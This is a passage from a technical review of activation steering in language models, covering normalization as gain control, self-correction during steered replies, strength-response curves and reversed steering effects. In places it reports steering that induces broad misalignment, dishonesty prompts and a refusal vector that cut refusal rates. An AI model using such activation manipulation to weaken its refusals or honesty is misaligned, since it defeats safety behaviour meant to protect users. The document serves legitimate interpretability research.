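They gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once. During the repetition, the model can predict each token by copying, and it becomes very confident. They then kept one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its average during the first occurrence. The entropy of the predictions, which measures how widely the model spreads probability across tokens, fell by up to 70%, which shows that the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence.

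The model copies using induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. When Stolfo and colleagues forced three of these heads to attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation fell almost to its level before the repetition. An internal signal therefore activates a neuron that changes the divisor, so this is learned gain control in the full sense.

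The mechanism slightly worsens correct predictions but prevents very large errors when the model is confidently wrong. Strong steering might trigger it, since over-steered models often repeat themselves, as in the earlier example of a reply made of emojis. The neuron would then make sampled text more varied without changing which token ranks first, so under greedy decoding it could not bring the reply back to the topic.

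Entropy neurons also usually have a small effect. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, disabling the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium changed the loss by only 0.1%. Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that move predictions towards or away from the overall frequency of each token. These neurons add different amounts to different tokens' scores, so they regulate confidence without controlling gain.

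### Recovery during a reply

Even if no layer weakens the vector, the model may still recover as it writes. McKenzie and colleagues studied this in Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models. They asked the models 38 practical questions, such as how to organize a closet or calculate a probability. At every token of the reply, they added a sparse autoencoder direction for an unrelated concept. They tuned the strength for each concept until first attempts at an answer scored about 30 out of 100 on average.

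Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each reply wherever the steered model explicitly started over, and scored each attempt for relevance. McKenzie and colleagues counted a recovery only if the last attempt scored higher than the first. In one example, they steered Llama 70B towards body positions while it explained probability. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a better explanation. The score rose from 0 to 75, although the new answer still included a stray reference to a law of optics.

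Llama 70B restarted in 7.4% of about 4,900 replies and recovered in 3.8%. The other models recovered in less than 1%. Without steering, no restarts occurred in 7,892 replies. Size may explain the difference between models, but their training and architecture also differ. The team also steered Llama 70B at 41% of its depth and the others at 48% to 62%, after finding that the earlier layer gave clearer results in Llama 70B.

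Llama 70B also recovered in 3.6% of 278 replies when steered with vectors made from the activations for random Wikipedia article titles, so the resistance does not depend on sparse autoencoders.

In a separate test of ten strengths, recovery was most common at an intermediate strength, slightly below the one at which first attempts average 30 points. It peaked there at 1.0% of replies. The rates were lower than in the main experiment because all concepts were steered at the same strength, which was too weak for some and too strong for others. Recovery is less common at the extremes because weak steering gives the model little to correct, and strong steering leaves it unable to write a coherent correction. This pattern can arise without any change in gain.

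### What triggers the restart

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether the model reacts to the vector or to its own text. They took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic replies and had the unsteered model continue them. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. On the same questions with steering on, the model restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of the restarts helped.

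The off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and the vector makes recovery harder. The steered rate is lower than in the main experiment partly because the test used questions that had already produced long off-topic replies, which excluded early corrections.

A second control looked at what happens after a restart, when the vector is still active. The team compared three kinds of steered text from 447 recoveries:

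| Steered text from Llama 3.3 70B | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| Reply with no text supplied | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an on-topic passage as long as the corrected text | 30.4 |
| Text the model wrote after its own restart | 54.5 |

On-topic text helps the model stay on topic, but it accounts for only about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the model's own correction may give better context than a generic passage, or that the restart may activate other mechanisms.

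Selection could also explain part of the gap, because the 447 recoveries by definition ended with an improved answer, while the continuations of supplied passages include failures. Restarting generation several times from just after each correction and scoring every result would remove this advantage.

On-topic context can also weaken steering without changing the vector's effect on token scores, increasing the divisor, or producing any output that opposes the vector. Suppose the vector always raises an off-topic token's score by 3 relative to an on-topic one. If the on-topic token would lead by 1 without steering, the off-topic token gets 88% of the probability the two share. If clearer context raises that lead to 6, the off-topic token gets about 5%.

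### Switching off 26 features

McKenzie and colleagues then looked for internal features that contribute to restarts. They compared Llama 70B's normal answers with the same answers paired with the wrong questions, and found 26 features whose activation differed. Setting these features to zero reduced the share of steered replies with a restart by about 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%, and lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Switching off random features with similar activity raised the recovery rate to 4.2%, a change within the margin of error.

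Only about half of the features were more active when the answer did not match the question, so they do not form a simple detector of off-topic text. On 20 new questions, switching off all 26 features lowered the recovery rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, but each condition had about 240 replies, so the difference was only three replies. The main result is stronger because it comes from nearly 4,900 replies per condition.

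Switching the features off slightly raised the average score of first attempts, from 26.3 to 27.4. If the features had been suppressing the steering vector, first attempts should have become less relevant. The features seem to affect whether the model starts again, not how strongly the vector acts before then.

Restarting also behaves like a writing habit that prompts and training can change. Telling Llama 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the share of replies with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%, while first-attempt scores stayed about the same. Training Llama 8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to improve the answer. None of this requires a change of gain, because a model can correct its output by reading its off-topic text and starting again.

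Recovery without an explicit restart is harder to assess. The team tried using a judge to detect gradual returns to the topic, but a human rater gave the replies that the judge had rated 8 or higher an average of only 3.3 out of 10. Some of those replies had never left the topic. The smaller models could therefore also recover gradually, without an explicit restart.

Gain control could still contribute after a restart. An experimenter could test this by running the same recovered reply with and without the vector and comparing the residual stream at tokens before and after the restart. If the vector's share of the normalized stream fell after the restart while its absolute size stayed the same, rescaling would be responsible. If its absolute size fell, later layers would be cancelling part of it. If neither changed, the context would be outweighing the vector.

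## How behaviour and coherence change with steering strength

If gain control weakens steering, the curve of behaviour against α should show it. Fixed rescaling would make the effect level off, and compensation with a ceiling would make it start only at larger α. Both shapes are common in published results, but they can also arise without internal gain control, because every language model ends by turning token scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

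### Three laws from a model without normalization

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive their theory for a model much simpler than a transformer, with no layers, attention or normalization. Each context has its own vector h, which training can set freely, and a single matrix turns h into token scores. Each concept is a separate group of tokens, such as the lower-case letters, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token is more likely after a context from its own concept than after a context from another concept. The theory also assumes the model has learned its training data's probabilities perfectly.

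Steering adds αv to h, where v is a difference of means. A token z then responds according to a single number:

M(z) = (mean of log p(z) over positive contexts) − (mean of log p(z) over negative contexts)

M is positive for tokens in the target concept and zero or negative for all others. Apart from a constant that is the same for every token, steering adds αM(z) to the score of token z. The softmax then gives the steered probability:

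p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(αM(z′))

The denominator is a sum over the whole vocabulary, so a token's probability can fall even when its score rises. Suppose a prompt ends in "I feel" and the next token can be "fine" (M = 0), "glad" (M = 1) or "ecstatic" (M = 2).

| | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 4 | α = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fine" | 90% | 74% | 43% | 13% | 3% | 0.05% |
| "glad" | 9% | 20% | 32% | 27% | 14% | 2% |
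| "ecstatic" | 1% | 6% | 26% | 60% | 84% | 98% |
| Both happy words | 10% | 26% | 57% | 87% | 97% | 99.9% |
| Increase in loss | 0 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 1.58 | 3.13 | 6.76 |

Most token probabilities rise and then fall, as "glad" does here. The probability of a token changes at the rate

p(z) × (M(z) − M̄)

where M̄ is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability as long as its M is above M̄. Steering keeps moving probability to tokens with a high M, so M̄ rises until it overtakes M(z). Tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower α than tokens inside it. The tokens with the highest M never peak, and those with the lowest M fall throughout.

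The target concept as a whole follows an S-shaped curve. If P is its total probability, then log(P / (1 − P)) grows at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. With a constant difference, the curve would be an exact logistic function. It starts slowly because the concept's tokens are rare, and it levels off because the other tokens have little probability left to lose. Concepts that contain neither the highest nor the lowest values of M eventually disappear. (The paper's text describes them as returning to their unsteered probability, but its formula gives a limit of zero.)

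The loss grows with the square of α near zero:

increase in loss ≈ ½ α² × (variance of M, averaged over contexts)

In the example, doubling α from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly quadruples the increase in loss, from 0.0006 to 0.0025. This quadratic growth is not unique to steering. A perfectly trained model is at a minimum of its loss, and near a smooth minimum, a small change in any direction raises the loss roughly in proportion to the square of the change's size.

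All three laws hold without any internal normalization, so finding them in a real model is not evidence for gain control. The softmax has the form of divisive normalization, but it acts after the last layer, when every layer has already received v. It also doesn't change the ranking of the tokens.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the laws on models from the GPT-2, Gemma 3, Qwen3, Llama 2 and Mistral families, and on a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters that they trained. The largest model had 8 billion parameters. They steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics.

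Single tokens rose and fell in all the model families. At α = 200, a few tokens dominated, and they usually fitted the concept when steering was applied at middle or late layers. Steering towards joy favoured words such as "happiness" and "laughter", and steering towards mathematics favoured "algebra" and "Pythagorean". When steering was applied at the last layer, the dominant tokens were also the ones with the most extreme M, as the theory predicts. This was generally not the case at intermediate layers, so the layers after the steered one change which tokens are favoured.

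The team measured the concept as a whole by sampling 32 replies to each of 12 prompts at every strength and having another model, Gemma 3 12B, judge whether the concept was present. The curves of concept presence against strength were mostly S-shaped. They were more erratic for early layers, for Llama 2 and for harder concepts such as lying. At some strengths, punctuation became the most likely next token and displaced words related to the concept.

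The judge accepted any word related to the concept, even in a meaningless sentence. These curves can therefore stay near 100% well past the steering strength at which the text becomes useless. If the judge had also required coherent text, the curves would rise and then fall.

The judge's mistakes also distorted one curve. When the team steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the judge's score for evil rose, dipped and rose again. The judge had counted words like "cold" and "sad" in the early replies as evil, and a stricter prompt with examples of what not to count removed most of the early rise. The original curve could easily be mistaken for a correction by later layers.

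In every model, the loss on a million tokens of web text followed a U shape, rising as α moved away from 0 in either direction. It stopped growing at large positive or negative α.

### The limit of very large α

The simple theory does not explain that plateau. In the example with three words, the loss never levels off, and each extra unit of α eventually adds about 1.89. Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore prove a separate result for transformers with normalization. As α grows, the token scores approach

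W N(v)

where N is the final normalization and W is the matrix that turns the stream into scores. For large negative α, N(−v) takes the place of N(v).

The steered stream is h + αv + R(α), where R is the later layers' contribution. R stays bounded, as described earlier, so αv makes up nearly the whole stream when α is large enough. The final normalization then divides out α and leaves only the direction of v. The scores stop changing, so the loss stops growing.

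This plateau depends on normalization, but it is a poor example of a model resisting steering, because the vector completely determines the output whatever the prompt. Normalization limits how large the scores become, so several tokens can keep a share of the probability, whereas in the simple theory the tokens with the highest M would receive all of it.

A vector that outweighs the prompt could also override the prompt's language. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that strong emotion vectors made Qwen2.5 models produce Chinese words with the intended emotional meaning. As steering strength increases in its sweeps, behaviour flips, then steering is useful over a range of strengths, and then the text collapses.

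The limit applies only at the steered token positions. In an early experiment on GPT2-XL, a researcher added an enormous vector to a few positions near the start of the prompt. At those positions, the layers after the addition did not change the prediction, because their outputs were tiny next to the vector. The model could still continue the text sensibly.

Normalization also explains this. Attention reads a normalized copy of the steered positions, so once the vector dominates them, making it ten times longer changes almost nothing for the rest of the text. Later positions have ordinary residual streams. If they do not depend on the information that the vector has overwritten, the text can stay coherent at any α. Fixed rescaling can therefore make a steering effect level off without ruining the text, but only if the operator leaves most positions unsteered.

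### Probabilities and scores

Normalization is hard to detect from a probability curve at ordinary steering strengths. Suppose the steering vector v is added at the last layer, where the stream has length 100 and v has length 1 and is perpendicular to it. The leading token starts 5 points ahead of the target token, and each unit of α adds 0.1 to the target's score, ignoring any change in the normalization divisor.

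| | α = 0 | α = 10 | α = 50 | α = 100 | α = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's lead in score, divisor held fixed | −5 | −4 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Target's lead in score, ordinary RMSNorm | −5 | −3.98 | 0 | 3.5 | 7.9 |
| Target's probability, divisor held fixed | 0.7% | 1.8% | 50% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Target's probability, ordinary RMSNorm | 0.7% | 1.8% | 50% | 97.2% | 99.96% |

The two probability curves never differ by more than 5 percentage points, but the scores differ much more. With a fixed divisor, the target's lead in score grows linearly, while with ordinary normalization it levels off towards 10, showing the same diminishing returns as at a single normalization layer. An experimenter looking for gain control should therefore plot differences between scores, which the softmax leaves unchanged.

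Averaging over prompts can also hide the shape of each prompt's curve. *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which fill in many token positions over repeated steps, and shows that each example can need a different minimum strength, so a constant α can be too strong for some and too weak for others. Even if every prompt switched abruptly at its own threshold, the average could still be a smooth S-curve. A smooth average therefore does not rule out compensation with a ceiling.

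### Effects that start late

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered thirteen Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models while they summarized conversations, news and scientific papers. They used difference-of-means vectors from 100 pairs of texts and strengths from −5 to 5. These are the average scores for news summaries by the 1-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Property | α = −2 | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
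|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on the chosen topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Positive sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Raising the steering strength from 1 to 2 has a larger effect on all three properties than raising it from 0 to 1. Fixed rescaling would produce the opposite pattern, because a perpendicular vector has the most effect per unit of strength at the lowest strengths. The result is consistent with compensation up to a limit, but also with the lower half of an S-shaped response curve.

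Braun and colleagues attribute the late start for toxicity to safety training. Safety training could cause this delay without creating a mechanism that counteracts the vector. Suppose steering adds 3 to the log-odds of a toxic reply. If the log-odds start at −3, the probability rises from 5% to 50%. If safety training has lowered them to −10, the same vector raises the probability to only 0.1%, and the model seems not to respond.

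Their experiments with prompts support this simpler explanation. A prompt that asks for the same behaviour should raise the starting log-odds and shift the whole curve towards lower α. In Gemma 3 12B, moving sentiment by 0.5 took a steering strength of about 1.5 without a matching prompt, but only 0.5 with one. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, toxicity rose strongly at moderate strengths only when the prompt also asked for it. However, a prompt might also weaken whatever opposes the vector, so these results do not rule out compensation.

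### Effects that peak or collapse

At a strength of 5, the summaries broke down and their topic scores fell. As strength increased, models first invented facts that suited the vector, such as happy events missing from the source, and then repeated words associated with it. Larger models tolerated stronger steering. Braun and colleagues suggest that the extra layers in larger models absorb the disturbance, but a vector that is shorter relative to the residual stream would have the same effect.

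The range between too little steering and too much can be narrow. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) added difference-of-means vectors to the first sixteen layers of Qwen3.5-27B to make the model broadly misaligned. At α = 1, all 313 replies passed a coherence threshold, but only one met the paper's criterion for misalignment. At α = 3, only 63 replies were coherent, and at α = 5, only 4 were. The paper does not interpret this drop as a phase transition. The vectors added at the sixteen layers also accumulate, so their total is much longer than a single addition at the same α.

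Accuracy can rise and then fall as steering gets stronger, even when normalization hardly changes. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) computed a new direction at every token to increase the model's confidence in its top prediction. In Llama 3.2 1B, the best strengths raised accuracy from 50.9% to 54.1% on common-sense questions and from 34.2% to 36.2% on mathematics. Accuracy rose at first with the steering strength α, but had started to fall by α = 0.5.

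In this method, α is the length of the added vector, which is always perpendicular to the stream. If the stream has length 10, a vector of length 0.5 changes the divisor by only about 0.1%. Liu and colleagues suggest that strong steering distorts the representation and disrupts reasoning. Unless the stream is unusually short, this explains the fall better than a loss of gain does.

### Uniform and targeted steering

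*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) compares steering every token with steering only the tokens that seem to need it. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B and Llama 3.3 70B system prompts telling them to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered them back towards honesty or compassion.

Uniform steering adds αv everywhere at one layer, with v scaled so that α = 1 equals the average gap between good and bad replies. The two targeted methods use a classifier's boundary along the same direction and leave tokens on the good side unchanged. One moves every other token to a fixed target. The other adds

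2α(m − ρ)

along the direction, where ρ is the token's position and m is the boundary. At α = 1, this reflects the token to the other side of the boundary, and larger values push it further. The same α therefore means something different in each method.

The table gives the results for Qwen3.6-27B at the best setting for each method. A judge scored each property from 0 to 100.

| | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
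|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system prompt, no steering | 94 | 95 | 83 | 95 |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 31 | 94 | 20 | 91 |
| Uniform steering | 80 | 93 | 71 | 95 |
| Moving tokens to a target | 66 | 92 | 77 | 95 |
| Reflecting tokens | 54 | 93 | 78 | 95 |

Uniform steering was best for honesty and worst for compassion. The coherence scores are high partly because Herbster and colleagues looked for settings that kept at least 90% of normal coherence.

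The best honesty result came from α = 5, the highest strength tested, where activations lay roughly 50 standard deviations from the average for honest replies along the steering direction. Text can evidently stay fluent even when activations are far outside their usual range in one direction.

General ability declined more. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, both targeted methods kept Qwen within about 2.5 points of its unsteered score. Uniform compassion steering lowered the score, which collapsed at higher strengths. In Llama, uniform steering lowered the score by about 13 points for honesty and 7 for compassion, and stronger compassion steering pushed accuracy below 25%, the level expected from guessing.

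Targeted methods do little on benchmark questions whose tokens already lie on the good side of the boundary, so their advantage does not mean that the model handles the vector better. In Llama, neutral tokens often lay on the wrong side of the honesty boundary, and moving them to the target lowered the MMLU score from 82.2% to 65.8%.

Another test of steering against toxicity shows that a coherence score can miss a large loss in answer quality. On Llama, uniform steering at α = 3 raised the non-toxicity score from 20 to 85, with a coherence score of 90.5. But when steered and unsteered answers to ordinary instructions were compared, the steered model won only 37% of comparisons at α = 1, 6% at α = 3 and 1% at α = 4, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. These comparisons used a layer three layers later than the toxicity scores, but the contrast is large enough to matter despite that difference.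 The coherence judge mainly assessed the quality of the language, which a model can preserve while ignoring what the user asked for.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a different steering method. Replies with the lowest coherence score were accurate 30% to 35% of the time, while those with the highest score were accurate 70% to 90% of the time. But across individual replies, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was only about 0.30 in both an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Coherence therefore accounts for about 9% of the variation in accuracy, and many coherent replies are wrong.

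Dilution of the context would make a model stop addressing the user's request while its text stays fluent. The attention shifts described earlier, or ordinary damage to the representation, would have the same effect.

Some of the damage also builds up over a conversation. With uniform compassion steering at α = 2, the share of repeated four-word sequences within Llama's replies rose from about 4% to 18% over nine turns. The strength stayed the same, so the model was probably picking up repetition from its own earlier replies. At α = 4 and above, single replies grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, close to the limit of 1,024. This could happen if the vector raises the scores of compassionate words but not the score of the token that ends a reply, because the softmax would then make that token less likely.

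### Telling gain control from damage

In plain damage, v reaches the later layers at full strength, but those layers compute poorly because the activation is unlike the ones they saw in training. *Why Steering Works* (2026) builds its theory on this idea, assuming that ordinary activations lie near a curved surface and that the model works less well the further steering pushes an activation from it. In this theory, behaviour depends on both the shift along v and this "validity decay", while general ability depends mainly on the decay. Its formulas fit measured curves well across settings. But the decay is a general penalty for strong steering, so a good fit does not show whether the decay comes from distance to the surface or from normalization shrinking the context.

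Other measurements would distinguish the explanations better. The table lists the curves to expect when an experimenter holds the text fixed, plots the target token's lead in score against α, and records the loss.

| Cause | Target's lead in score | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax competition alone | Straight line, even though probability follows an S-curve | Neither the divisor nor the amount of v in the stream explains the S-curve |
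| Fixed rescaling | Bends when αv becomes comparable in length to the stream | Holding the divisors fixed straightens the line |
| Proportional compensation | Straight line with a lower slope | Later layers remove the same fraction of v at every α |
| Compensation with a ceiling | Nearly flat, then steeper | Later layers remove almost all of v until the threshold |
| Plain damage | May keep rising or become irregular as the loss grows | Restoring the divisors and the missing part of v does not repair the text |

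These shapes are idealized. Attention and the MLPs are non-linear, so a curve can bend without any change in gain. The check in the last column therefore matters more than the shape.

If the rescaling is fixed, dilution should also cause the same loss for any two vectors with the same length and the same angle to the stream, and the bends for different tokens should line up when α is plotted as a fraction of the stream's length. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Braun and colleagues found that a toxicity vector harmed summaries at lower strengths than a sentiment vector, which hints that damage depends on the vector's direction instead. But they compared the vectors at the same α, and the vectors may have had different lengths.

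The experimenter also needs separate measures of the intended shift and the damage, since *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* found that changing the residual stream's norm can affect fluency far more than the target behaviour. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) detects damage with simple text statistics that flag very short or repetitive replies. To test for the shift, it runs the steered text through the unsteered model and checks whether that model's activations move in the intended direction. This measures what the text expresses without counting the steering vector itself.

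*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) studies yes-or-no decisions about whether to act. It separates a model's general leaning towards one answer (its criterion) from its ability to distinguish cases where it should act from cases where it shouldn't (its sensitivity). Successful steering should move the criterion without changing sensitivity. The paper looked for steering strengths that do this in sixteen models. In one, a Qwen3 reasoning model, no strength kept sensitivity stable.

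A lower gain just before the decision would shrink the difference between the two kinds of case and the variation within each kind by the same factor, so it would not reduce sensitivity. If sensitivity falls when an operator steers the last layer, the final division alone is therefore unlikely to be the cause.

Steering the last layer also provides a baseline for the other curves, because no later layer can compensate and only the final normalization can make the target's lead change nonlinearly with steering strength. If the lead rises immediately with last-layer steering but stays flat at first with middle-layer steering, the layers in between cause the flat stretch. Tracking v through those layers would then show whether they removed it or failed to respond to it.

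## When steering produces the opposite effect

The best evidence on how often steering backfires comes from studies that score each input separately. Gain control is one of several possible causes.

### How often steering backfires

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues were the first to analyse steering effects input by input. They tested the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B on 40 datasets of questions with two possible answers, A and B, one of which matches the behaviour being steered. For each question, they added a difference-of-means vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, recorded the score of the matching answer minus the score of the other, and fitted a straight line to the results. They called a question "anti-steerable" if this line sloped downwards. Every behaviour had some anti-steerable questions,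 and in several datasets almost half were anti-steerable.

A 2025 replication, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used 36 datasets of the same kind and seven ways of writing the training prompts. It measured the effect of steering by comparing a strength of 1 with no steering, instead of fitting a line. Steering had the opposite effect on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. The model was again Llama 2 7B, so the result confirms the earlier finding but doesn't show whether it holds for newer models.

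Average effects are much more dependable than individual ones. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, choosing each layer and strength on one set of questions and testing them on another. With benchmark losses limited to 3 percentage points, 55 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction had a usable strength, and 48 of those reliably moved the average in the intended direction on the new questions. However, these settings had already worked on the first set, and the average can move in the intended direction even when many individual answers move the opposite way.

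The results were less consistent when the models wrote free text. Another model judged replies to 24 prompts per behaviour, using the strengths that had worked on the two-answer questions:

| Average score from 0 to 4 | Steered away from the behaviour | No steering | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

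Steering towards refusal slightly reduced it, and steering away from hallucination increased it. Both changes are small for this number of prompts.

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger reversal. A vector meant to strengthen refusal of harmful requests cut the refusal rate from 78% to as low as 36% in Qwen2.5 7B, and from 62% to as low as 24% in Llama 3.1 8B. The paper also gives "anti-steer rates" for single tokens, but these are not comparable with the figure of one third, because they include every input for which the steered model gives the target token less probability than an opposing token, even if steering has narrowed the gap. Random vectors score 60% to 86% on this measure in most conditions.

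A trait can also become less visible as steering strength rises without reversing. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. Most traits became less visible as strength rose, because they had peaked at a low strength before the text broke down. The steered replies could still show more of the trait than unsteered ones.

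Methods that add no vector can also make a model worse. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested DoLa, a method meant to make answers more factual by comparing token probabilities between layers. DoLa lowered one truthfulness score of Qwen 2 72B from 0.63 to 0.46. Gain control cannot explain that result because DoLa adds no vector for it to act on.

### Why division cannot flip a sign

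RMSNorm divides by a positive number, so it can weaken a vector's contribution but not reverse it. The total effect can reverse only if the change in gain also acts on a difference that existed before steering.

Suppose the model can continue with behaviour A, which has a score of 1, or behaviour B, which has a score of 3. Steering adds 1 to A's score and 0.5 to B's, but it also multiplies the gain by 1.83.

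| | Score of A | Score of B | A's lead | A's probability against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1 | 3 | −2 | 12% |
| Steering, same gain | 2 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 18% |
| Steering, gain 1.83 times as high | 3.7 | 6.4 | −2.7 | 6% |

The vector favours A, yet A becomes half as likely, because the higher gain stretches what remains of B's lead. In general, if A's lead is d, steering adds δ to it and the gain changes by a factor g, the new lead is

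g(d + δ)

With d = −2 and δ = 0.5, steering backfires if g exceeds 1.33.

Such an increase happens only if the vector shortens the stream. At a gain of 1.83, the stream is 55% as long as before, which could happen if the vector shrinks a large outlier. A vector 17% as long as the stream can raise the gain by a factor of at most 1.2. In the example, an increase of that size would cause a reversal only if steering added less than 0.34 to A's lead.

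Steering vectors more often lengthen the stream, which shrinks the lead of a target that is already ahead. Suppose A leads B by 2. If steering adds 0.5 to that lead but makes the stream 1.41 times as long, the lead falls to 1.77 and A's probability falls from 88% to 85%. In both examples, the change in gain doesn't alter the ranking of A and B. Azizi and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the top-ranked token, so the final division alone cannot have turned refusals into compliance in their experiment.

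At earlier normalization layers, a lower gain can also push a neuron that supports the target below its threshold. Restoring the divisor should undo this kind of reversal.

### Comparing the two signs of a vector

A simple way to look for this is to steer with both αv and −αv. If v is at right angles to the stream, both lengthen it equally and change the gain by the same factor, while the vector's own push changes sign. The two parts can be separated as follows:

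push = (effect of αv − effect of −αv) / 2

shared effect = (effect of αv + effect of −αv) / 2

The division in the final normalization can shrink a perpendicular steering vector's push but cannot reverse it. Changes in gain appear in the shared effect, and so does most general damage to the text.

For refusal, this calculation gives a push of +0.13 and a shared effect of −0.24 in Raj's results. The vector still pushed towards refusal, but the shared effect, which occurred whether the vector was added or subtracted, was larger. For hallucination, the push is about zero and the shared effect is +0.22. These figures are approximate because Raj chose the strengths for the two directions separately. Recording the divisors would show whether a change in gain contributed to the shared effect.

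The comparison also limits what rescaling can explain in the 2024 study. Tan and colleagues fitted their lines over equal positive and negative strengths, and an effect that is the same for both signs adds nothing to the slope. The final division could make the slope negative only if v points partly along the stream. Near zero strength, the slope of A's lead is then

δ − d (v·h) / ‖h‖²

where δ is now the push per unit of α. If v is 20% as long as the stream and has a cosine of 0.5 with it, A's existing lead must be more than ten times δ for the slope to turn negative. That is possible when the push is weak, but it is unlikely to account for almost half the questions in a dataset. The 2025 replication compared one positive strength with no steering, so its count could include more cases in which rescaling shrank an existing lead.

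Another control is to steer with a random vector that has the same length as the real vector and the same angle to the residual stream. If rescaling causes a reversal, the random vector should cause it too. Raj used random vectors of equal length, and their average effect was close to zero, while the real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124. Opposite shifts on different questions could cancel in the random vectors' average, so ruling out a role for gain would require scoring the control question by question.

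### Poorly estimated directions

A vector can point the wrong way because the operator computed it from too few examples. In the 2025 replication, vectors computed from 5 to 30 examples varied widely, while those computed from 200 to 500 were nearly identical, with cosines above 0.99. The main experiments used 250 examples, and a third of questions still moved the wrong way, so sampling noise is an unlikely cause there.

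Error in estimating the steering vector is a more plausible cause of the refusal reversal than immediate rescaling, because Azizi and colleagues computed each vector from only 20 pairs of texts. An experimenter could test this by computing several vectors from different samples and scaling them to the same length. If vectors at the same angle to the residual stream have opposite effects on refusal, the reversal comes from estimation error rather than immediate rescaling.

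Azizi and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which a small part of the vector does most of the harm. They defined a loss that is low when the model is likely to begin with a chosen token, such as "I" for a refusal. They then estimated the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to v, which measures how sharply the response curves in each direction. From v they subtracted its components along the 15 directions e₁ to e₁₅ with the strongest curvature:

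v′ = v − Σᵢ (eᵢ·v) eᵢ

The subtracted part made up only 1% to 5% of v's squared length, yet the corrected vector raised refusal to 88–98% in Qwen and 74–76% in Llama. It also beat the original vector in all 25 free-text tests, which covered sentiment and sycophancy as well as refusal.

This is good evidence against immediate rescaling as the cause. Removing 5% of a vector's squared length shortens it by less than 3%. If v is half as long as the stream and roughly at right angles to it, the removed part is at most 11% as long as the stream, so removing it changes the next divisor by at most about 10%. That is too little to move refusal from 36% to above its normal rate.

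At layer 10 of Qwen, both signs of the original vector reduced refusal, so the vector didn't simply have the wrong sign. Steering with −v gave a refusal rate of 68%, compared with 78% without steering and 98% with the corrected vector. The team detected refusals mainly by keywords, and at a strength of 5 the sharp part alone made 70% to 100% of the text incoherent, so some of the missing refusals may have been garbled replies.

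The sharp part could still change the gain at later layers, for instance by making a layer write a different amount into an outlier dimension. To test this, an experimenter could add only the sharp part and hold the later divisors at their unsteered values. If refusal recovered, the sharp directions would be acting through the gain.

### Spurious features in the training pairs

The texts in the positive and negative sets may differ in something besides the behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that a vector's effect often depended on whether the answer matching the behaviour was labelled A or B, and on whether it was "Yes" or "No". These details explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

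Steering can backfire on some questions without any change in gain. Suppose a vector adds 0.5 to the lead of the matching answer but also adds 1 to the score of the letter B. The matching answer's lead then rises by 1.5 when that answer is B and falls by 0.5 when it is A. If A and B match equally often, the lead falls on half the questions, although the average effect is still +0.5.

Tan and colleagues had already assigned the letters at random when they built the vectors, so the bias does not come from an unequal number of As and Bs. Random assignment cancels a constant difference between the letters, but some difference would remain in the vector if the model separated the two answers more strongly when the matching one was B. The preferred letter also differed between datasets, so no single correction would work for all of them.

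The most direct test is to swap the answer letters on the same question. This hardly changes the text, and the experimenter can check that the divisors stay about the same. If the sign of the effect changes, the vector must contain information about the letters. Removing the letter direction from v and rescaling v to its original length should then make the reversals disappear.

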